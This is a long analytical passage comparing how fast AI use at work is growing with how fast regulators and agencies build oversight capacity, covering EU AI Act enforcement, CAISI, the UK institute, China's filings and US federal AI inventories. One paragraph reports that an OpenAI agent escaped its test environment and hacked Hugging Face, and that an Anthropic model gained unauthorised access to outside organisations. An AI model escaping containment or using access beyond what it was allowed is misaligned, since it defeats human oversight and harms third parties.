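Gallup's figures suggest that frequent use is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's results for August 2025, from questions that match those of August 2026.

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | 18% |
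| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | 39% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Inspectors would have to increase their work by 60% in a year if the need for checking grew in proportion to the number of daily users, but by 18% if it grew with the number of people who use AI at all.

The Real-Time Population Survey shows a less dramatic rise. Allen reports that daily use at work rose by 32% in the year to November 2025, about as fast as overall use. The average user's weekly hours of AI use at work have been flat since late 2024, so total hours have grown roughly in line with the number of users. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that workers used generative AI in only 1% to 7% of all work hours in late 2024.

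Neither measure alone shows how much oversight is needed. A marketing assistant who rewrites emails with a chatbot all day needs hardly any supervision, while a caseworker who asks one every few months whether to take a child into care needs a great deal. Gallup would count the assistant as a daily user and put the caseworker in its least frequent group.

Breadth still matters because it makes the serious uses harder to find. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses it for that task, while task and individual together explain 44%. One insurance clerk may therefore use AI while another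 with the same job title does not, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the staff list.

People also tend to find new uses for AI as they gain experience. After accounting for occupation and the number of tasks in the job, Bick and colleagues found that workers who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. They acknowledge that part of this difference may arise because enthusiasts start earlier. But they also found that people are more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks lend themselves to it, which fits the idea that skills carry over from one task to another. If so, some workers who start with harmless uses will move on to more serious ones.

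The same paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use generative AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who do them. "Shallow" means that many people who do a task don't use AI for it, not that the uses are trivial.

Records of chatbot conversations also leave this unclear, because they seldom show the user's job. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of just 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of another task. The text could be a staff newsletter or a legal document, and a mistake in the legal document could make a client lose the case.

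### AI agents

AI agents could increase the need for oversight without changing any of these figures. Suppose 100 office workers each give a chatbot ten instructions a day and read every answer before using it, for a total of 1,000 answers. If five of them switch to agents that take 40 steps per instruction, those agents will take 2,000 steps a day that nobody approves individually. A survey would still show 100 daily users. Hours of use might even fall, because people can do other work while an agent runs.

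The headline questions in the American surveys don't separate agents from chatbots, so they can suggest an upper limit on agent use but can't show how fast it is spreading. Someone who knowingly runs an agent built on a language model would presumably answer yes to a question about generative AI, so as of May 2026 probably no more than 45% of American workers used such agents for their jobs. The limit is much higher in computing. In Bick's task data, which cover August 2025 to May 2026, 79% of software developers and 82% of network and systems administrators used generative AI at work. Administrators control systems that whole organisations depend on, so a mistake by an agent they run could affect many other people.

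Between May and July 2026, senior executives in seven countries told researchers how they expected their firms to use AI over the next three years. According to Stanford's summary, only 4% of firms, on net, expect to go from using no AI to using some. The largest planned increases are in data processing with machine learning and in robotics and autonomous vehicles. Like software agents, robots and autonomous vehicles act without a person approving every step, but they raise different problems.

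Such forecasts are uncertain. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared the Census Bureau's figures with what businesses had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their predictions were close by late 2025, though they looked ahead only six months rather than three years.

### Is adoption slow where the stakes are high?

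Gallup found that 29% of employees in finance used AI daily in August 2026, second only to technology at 44%. Professional services came third at 24%, and no other industry exceeded 17%. The share of financial firms using AI more than doubled in the year to September 2025, based on the Census Bureau's old question. Finance doesn't fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view, which holds that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm.

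Gallup's 2025 figures, reported by HR Grapevine (2025), put AI use at least a few times a year at 37% in health care, compared with 58% in finance. Allen cautions that the official categories can make health care look slower to adopt AI than it is, because they count drug companies as manufacturing and many research firms as professional services.

Industry averages are a crude test, however, since a bank employee may use AI only to prepare slides. For a better test, the economists used Bick's task data to compare actual use with a prediction based on how much a language model could speed up each task. This partly separates tasks that people avoid giving to AI from tasks that a chatbot can't do, such as drawing blood.

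| Task | Workers who use generative AI for it | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Order medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Operate office equipment | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| Test sites or materials for environmental hazards | 37.9% | 8.9% |
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% | 27.8% |

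The medical tasks support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but legal research and hazard testing do not, even though a missed precedent or an undetected pollutant can do serious harm. Low use does not always mean high stakes either, as the figures for office equipment and receptionists show. Among receptionists, 8% use generative AI, against a predicted 54%.

Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability hold back the medical uses. They observe that occupations with more use than predicted tend to give workers more freedom over how they do their jobs. Such constraints explain the pattern better than high stakes alone, because about 80% of financial advisers and about 80% of chief executives use generative AI at work, and their decisions also greatly affect other people. If this explanation is right, adoption in medicine is slow partly because oversight already exists there,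 and could speed up if governments or hospitals relaxed their rules.

Some of the task figures may rest on only a few dozen responses, so they could be quite inaccurate. A yes answer doesn't show whether a doctor looked up a dose or let the model choose the drug. Even a low percentage can mean many people, since 4.9% of a million prescribers would be 49,000. The questions cover only generative AI, so they miss older kinds of software that score loan applicants or predict which patients will develop sepsis.

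Surveys of workers are also bad at detecting full automation. When software rejects a benefit claim by itself, there may be no caseworker to report that AI made the decision. These surveys will therefore miss more decisions as organisations automate more completely. Lists of the systems themselves, such as the AI inventories that US government agencies publish, are a better source.

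## How fast regulators are gaining staff, money and powers

Whether public oversight keeps up with AI use depends partly on how fast regulators' capacity grows. Counts of completed checks are rare, so most of the evidence concerns regulators' staff, money and legal powers.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission's AI Office, which alone supervises general-purpose models, and the 27 member states. Each state must name at least two authorities: a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because much still depends on the national authorities.

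The July 2026 amendment to the Act moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now also supervises systems whose developer made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a German firm uses OpenAI's model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a German authority is responsible for supervising the tool. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, some exceptions stay under national supervision, including financial institutions and border-control authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate EU body, supervises AI that the EU's own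 institutions use.

### National authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, Marcelin reports. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both required authorities, 12 that had partly done so and six that had designated neither.

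The figures of eight and nine use different criteria, so they do not show a rise. A state can have a contact point with only a market surveillance authority, but to be among the nine it also needs a notifying authority. Spain, for example, set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023 and made it the contact point. Its notifying authority still existed only in a draft law, so the institute classed Spain as partly finished.

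The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy was the only one of the EU's four largest economies among them. Germany's cabinet had approved a bill in February, but parliament had not yet passed it. Malta and Cyprus had finished, so a shortage of money or experts probably did not stop Germany and France from naming an authority. Some governments also wanted more time. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, Ireland asked the other states to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline, or else a pause before the Commission took legal action against late states.

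All 27 member states have listed the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data-protection regulators, as the Act also requires. Those bodies already existed, whereas naming a market surveillance authority usually takes a new national law. Naming an authority doesn't provide it with inspectors. The Act requires "adequate" technical, financial and human resources, but counting the states that have completed either task doesn't measure them. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was still reminding states that enforcement would depend on properly designated and resourced authorities.

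### The AI Office's headcount

Published figures for the AI Office's size are hard to compare because some cover the whole office, some only the units that enforce the Act, and some include unfilled posts. The office had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had more than 140 by spring 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The office had grown by about 12% in roughly eight months but was still about 20 people short of its target for the end of 2025.

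At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion by 38 people. That number matches the European Commission's estimate in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the July 2026 amendment, that the office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 filled by moving existing staff and 38 newly created. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models employed a total of 71 people, and that about 40 more positions would become available during 2027. The 38 and the 40 are probably the same posts, in which case most of the new staff had not started when enforcement began.

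The news site Forkast put the office's total staff at roughly 165 in August, which equals the 2025 figure of 125 plus the 40 future posts. A better estimate for that month is somewhat over 140, rising to about 180 if the office fills all 40.

The Commission requested the 38 new posts for the systems it was taking over from national authorities, and wrote that existing staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". Outsiders doubt that they are sufficient even for that. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people. The nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With 40 more people, the compliance and safety units would have about 111.

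Transformer gives several reasons why hiring is slow. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities. The post of lead scientific adviser, since filled, was still empty nine months after applications closed. No public body can match the companies' pay, but EU legislators or officials could change the citizenship rule and the slow procedures.

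### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate since 2 August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the office could enforce them. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official who found larger developers hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required.

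According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the EU AI Office can first demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the market. The fine for breaking the rules is up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusing information or access, the limit is 1% or €7.5 million.

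The European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Even so, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers.

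The AI Office's first hard case came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover models that a company is only testing. If they are right, the office has the staff and the power to request information but no mandate over the incidents themselves.

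*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which nonprofits, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals. The letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those claims. A small team can send 30 questionnaires, but testing 30 developers' models is harder for two units that have about two people per developer and other duties.

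### Why the high-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The amendment postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission blamed the postponement on delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies, and on a lack of guidance, compliance tools and harmonised standards.

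A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty, such as making a system accurate enough for its purpose, into requirements an engineer can test. A company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself, and a regulator may later reject its interpretation. The Commission argued that this uncertainty would raise costs and slow innovation.

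The Commission originally wanted to tie the start date to the standards. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Ireland was among those that preferred fixed dates, which the final law adopted. The rules will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them a second time.

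The delay has effects beyond 2028. Under the Commission's text, a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) warned that under the proposals, someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model and never find out.

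The lack of standards fits the structural explanation for why oversight trails AI use, because specialists still disagree about how to evaluate these systems. The political explanation better fits the failure of other governments to name authorities, since nine had done so. The amendment went from proposal to law in eight months, while the Act had taken more than three years. EU lawmaking therefore isn't always slow, although postponing a duty is easier than writing one.

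### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. After inflation, that is a small cut. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its current budget to about $15 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, the Institute for Progress reports, but prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can carry out large cyberattacks largely on its own. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs nearly $100 million.

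CAISI has also lost influence and leaders. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, and the director of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

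In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. US Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which helped American firms avoid them. Tests are less useful when their results are unpublished, because hospitals and banks can't act on results they haven't seen.

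Some of the work has moved to agencies that operate in secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. These agencies have far more money than CAISI, so the government's total capacity to test models may well have grown in 2026, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

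The same order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Access had been patchy before. According to the Institute for Progress, the cybersecurity agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models followed within weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that a licensing system exists in practice. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

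CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to withdraw it, but Transformer's sources suggest that CAISI's findings had little effect on the decision. The government had technical staff and access to the model, but it had no procedure for using the test results in the decision.

### Britain's two kinds of capacity

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. It began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The institute could grow quickly because it pays more than ordinary civil service jobs and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of vulnerabilities the institute found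 in their recent models, and those lists include none from CAISI.

The institute, however, relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it can't fine them or stop a release. It examines AI models, while existing regulators for fields such as medicines, finance, communications and data protection oversee the organisations that use them, each under its own law. In February 2024 the British government offered these regulators £10 million between them, a tenth of the institute's initial funding, to build up their AI skills. Three months later a House of Commons committee called the sum "clearly insufficient".

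### China's filing system

China publishes figures that are closer to a count of completed checks. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service they offer the public that is capable of influencing opinion, and file the service with the authorities. They test the model on a large bank of questions, many about politically forbidden content, and officials review the results before the service can launch.

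The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total therefore grew by about 370% from 64, a high rate mostly because the starting number was so small. Another 44 services completed the filing in the first quarter of 2025, somewhat below the 2024 average of about 60 a quarter.

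The regulator also lets companies complete a simpler local registration if their application uses a model already on file, so one examination can cover several products. In 2024, 105 applications were registered this way. The figures don't cover how thorough the reviews were or how many services failed, and a review aimed largely at censorship may miss a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

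### Growth rates, and why headcount is a weak measure

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all staff | Over 125 (September 2025) | Over 140 (spring 2026) | About 12% in eight months |
| AI Office, two enforcement units | 71 (July 2026) | About 111 (end of 2027, if all posts are filled) | About 56% in 17 months |
| CAISI, annual appropriation | $10 million (fiscal 2024) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | None |
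| CAISI, total funding | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | $27 million (requested for fiscal 2027) | 80%, if Congress agrees |
| China, services on file | 64 (end of 2023) | 302 (end of 2024) | About 370% in a year |

The AI Office's total staff grew by about 18% a year, and its enforcement units would grow by about 37% a year if the new staff arrive on time. The share of European firms using AI has more than doubled since 2023, growing by over 25% a year. The enforcement units could therefore keep pace with the number of firms using AI, though they start from a very low base and have more systems to supervise than before. CAISI's regular budget didn't grow. The pace varies widely between governments, which suggests that structural factors alone don't determine how fast regulators grow.

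Headcount is a poor measure of how much checking regulators do, however. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and only about half its staff work in the two enforcement units. It can also call on people who aren't in its headcount, including a panel of 60 outside experts. Ten engineers with a right to see source code may find out more than 50 who depend on what a company chooses to show them. The British institute, for example, has more people than the AI Office but less power. Headcount also doesn't reflect how many products one test covers.

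### Do existing regulators already have the capacity?

People who take the normal-technology view can reply that these new bodies are the wrong thing to count, because most AI is used in fields that governments already regulate, by organisations that inspectors already visit. On this view, a medicines regulator can check diagnostic software without a new agency. It has the legal power to demand records, and its staff know the hospitals and understand how a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

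Many EU governments have assigned AI enforcement to existing regulators. Ireland gave the task to 15 existing bodies, and Finland's enforcement authorities include its energy, transport and medicines regulators. For these countries, the AI Office's 140 staff are a small part of the public workforce that could examine AI. Counting only specialised AI bodies therefore understates oversight capacity, perhaps by a lot.

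But most of these regulators received a new duty on top of their old ones. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission acknowledged that member states have had trouble finding specialised staff for the authorities, and gave this as a reason for moving oversight of some systems to Brussels. Some regulators are also better suited to the task than others. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 European countries in April 2026 and found that nine had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. A telecoms regulator has engineers and experience with large technology companies, but little reason to know how an employer discriminates or how a bank decides on a loan.

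The argument that existing regulators can absorb the work is strongest on mandate and access, which they often have already. It is weaker on staff and methods. An inspector who now has to examine software as well as factories has no more working days than before. Whether regulators can absorb the work depends on how many of those days they spend on AI, which the counts of national authorities don't measure.

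## How well agencies and firms check their own AI use

Organisations that use AI are better placed to check it than any outside inspector, because they hold the records and employ the people who see the results. The US federal government is the easiest place to study how well they do this, because its agencies must publish their AI uses and the safeguards on the riskier ones. Firms rarely publish anything similar, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys.

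### The federal inventories

Each agency must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The 2024 figure is from December, and OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* had raised it to 2,133 by late January 2025. Measured from that revised count, the increase is 69%.

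Some of that increase reflects better reporting rather than more use of AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research projects, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%. Agencies also count AI uses inconsistently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages and others did not.

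Of the 3,611 uses, 1,040 were in operation, 1,479 were in development and 440 were pilots. Agencies will have much more to check if even half of the pilots and uses in development go ahead.

Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, the category that requires stricter checks. That is 27% more than the 351 they put in a similar category a year earlier, a much slower increase than in the inventory as a whole. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact.

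### What agencies must do for high-impact uses

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. A use that meets this test is high-impact even if a human makes the final decision, as when a loan officer nearly always follows a score that software produces.

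For each high-impact use, an agency has to carry out seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or model can send the system test questions and examine the answers.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
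- Monitor the system after deployment for worse performance and unexpected harm.
- Train the people who operate it to interpret its output.
- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

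An agency can keep a system running without all seven practices in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency can also decide that the use isn't high-impact after all.

The memorandum has no procedure for extending the deadline, although its predecessor, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024, had one. By December 2024, agencies had identified 227 AI uses that could affect rights or safety, and 206 of those had received extensions of up to a year, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that independent evaluations were among the practices for which agencies most often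 needed more time.

### How many safeguards were in place

There seems to be no official count of how many high-impact uses met the April 2026 deadline. The nearest substitute is *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally by the website AI Analytics based on OMB's published inventory data. It covers all 445 high-impact uses and counts independent review separately from the impact assessment.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Left blank |
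|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Agencies reported a finished impact assessment for 8% of high-impact uses and a working appeal process for fewer than 4%. These are minimum figures, because a blank field may mean that the agency did the work but didn't report it. Uses still in development also did not yet need every safeguard. Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information.

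The blanks also make it hard to tell whether agencies' oversight got worse. In December 2024 the government's CIO Council reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses then classed as affecting rights or safety. It isn't believable that the true share fell from 80% to 8% in little more than a year. Much of the drop is probably due to agencies disclosing less, above all Veterans Affairs. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the department's 2025 entries gave less detail on safeguards than those of the year before.

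Veterans Affairs filled in many of these gaps around the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on inquiries to 28 agencies, reports that the department completed the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact uses in operation and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department also reported full compliance, though its only high-impact use was a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.

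Five departments had published no update, including Justice and Homeland Security, which have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs. Earlier in the year, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. In January, FedScoop reported that immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, while its impact assessment was still in progress.

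Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department didn't class as high-impact. A waiver has to be justified in writing, reported to OMB within 30 days and renewed every year, so the other two options were easier.

### Reclassified, retired and returned to pilot

Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that reduced what the department had to show. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the tool's published safeguard information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader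 back to pilot status, though it had been in operation since September 2025, and erased its safeguard fields too.

Some changes clearly reduced risk. ICE retired Hurricane Score, a model it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The Department of Homeland Security also raised the classification of at least one tool, used for airport screening, to high-impact.

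When an agency downgrades an AI use from high-impact, the system officially needs less oversight even though it does the same work. A downgrade can still be correct. The Energy Department took two general-purpose Microsoft assistants off its high-impact list, and an assistant that drafts emails probably doesn't need an appeals process. Agencies classed 110 uses as "presumed high-impact" but then decided they were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their stricter status and eight had gained it. In over half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

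That test is hard to apply consistently. Within Homeland Security, ICE dropped uses from the high-impact category when the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept uses in the category even when the output was not the "sole basis" for one. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Many more uses would then count as high-impact, and agencies would need more staff to check them.

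In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This is the narrower reading of M-25-21, which presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The EU's AI Act treats software that ranks applicants as high-risk.

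### Old recommendations and missing staff

Before most of this growth, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that 15 were incomplete or inaccurate (*Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, 2023). Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to correct their inventories or carry out existing duties under law or policy.

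By July 2025, 19 months later, three agencies had implemented four of GAO's 35 recommendations, and the other 16 agencies had implemented none, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). One of the four required no further work because an order President Biden had already signed contained the plan GAO wanted. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and OMB replaced its guidance in April, so some agencies may have waited because the rules were changing. But an agency needs an accurate list of its AI under any rules. GAO has told Congress that Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, had not implemented GAO's recommendation to update its AI inventory.

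Staffing is part of the explanation. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical staff since 2016, and fewer than 3% mentioned AI skills. Listings that mentioned them rose to 318 in 2024, when the Biden administration was recruiting AI specialists. From the start of 2025 to spring 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. If the two figures count the same kind of job, the monthly rate fell by more than half while the number of reported AI uses rose by 69%. Listings measure recruitment, not the number of specialists employed, but that may have fallen too. Many of the new specialists were still on probation when the second Trump administration began cutting the workforce, and probationary employees are easier to dismiss.

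Agencies also depend on contractors for systems they have trouble judging. Contractors had a part in developing 72% of the systems in operation for which the inventories state the developer. In a 2026 review of AI purchasing, some officials told GAO they had difficulty finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals. In another review, on the tax service, GAO recommended that the agency identify its skill gaps and draw up an AI workforce plan.

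Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at an event that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let AI agents work without a person watching only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored its networks continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event. Rojas was speaking about AI in general. The memorandum still requires human oversight for high-impact uses, of which his department reports only four.

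These results fit the political view, that oversight trails because governments don't fund or insist on it, better than the structural view. All the agencies had the same rule and the same deadline, and they had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024. Veterans Affairs completed its entries for 90 systems on time, while Homeland Security, which had fewer systems, took three months longer. Homeland Security had been through two government shutdowns, but those were also political. The speed of AI did matter somewhat. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year, and officials at four agencies complained that the technology was changing so fast that it was hard to set policies for it.

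### What internal oversight consists of

A firm that takes AI oversight seriously needs much the same oversight system as an agency, with six main parts. Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applications.

A bank first needs an inventory of its AI software, so that somebody outside the lending department knows the software exists and what it is for. Inventories go out of date quickly. ICE's public inventory still listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in development when officers had been using it for months.

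The software then needs one named person who answers for its results. If the lending department thinks IT is responsible, and IT thinks the vendor is, nobody will look into a rise in complaints. The named person should have the authority to refuse a launch and know enough about lending to recognise a bad decision.

The bank can reject software most easily at the approval stage, before the software is in use. Someone outside the lending department tests the software on past applications, compares rejection rates between groups and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Approval can become a bottleneck when there are many proposals. The Library of Congress, which lets staff try out AI in a supervised setting, often receives more proposals than it can support, its director of digital strategy said at the event where Rojas spoke.

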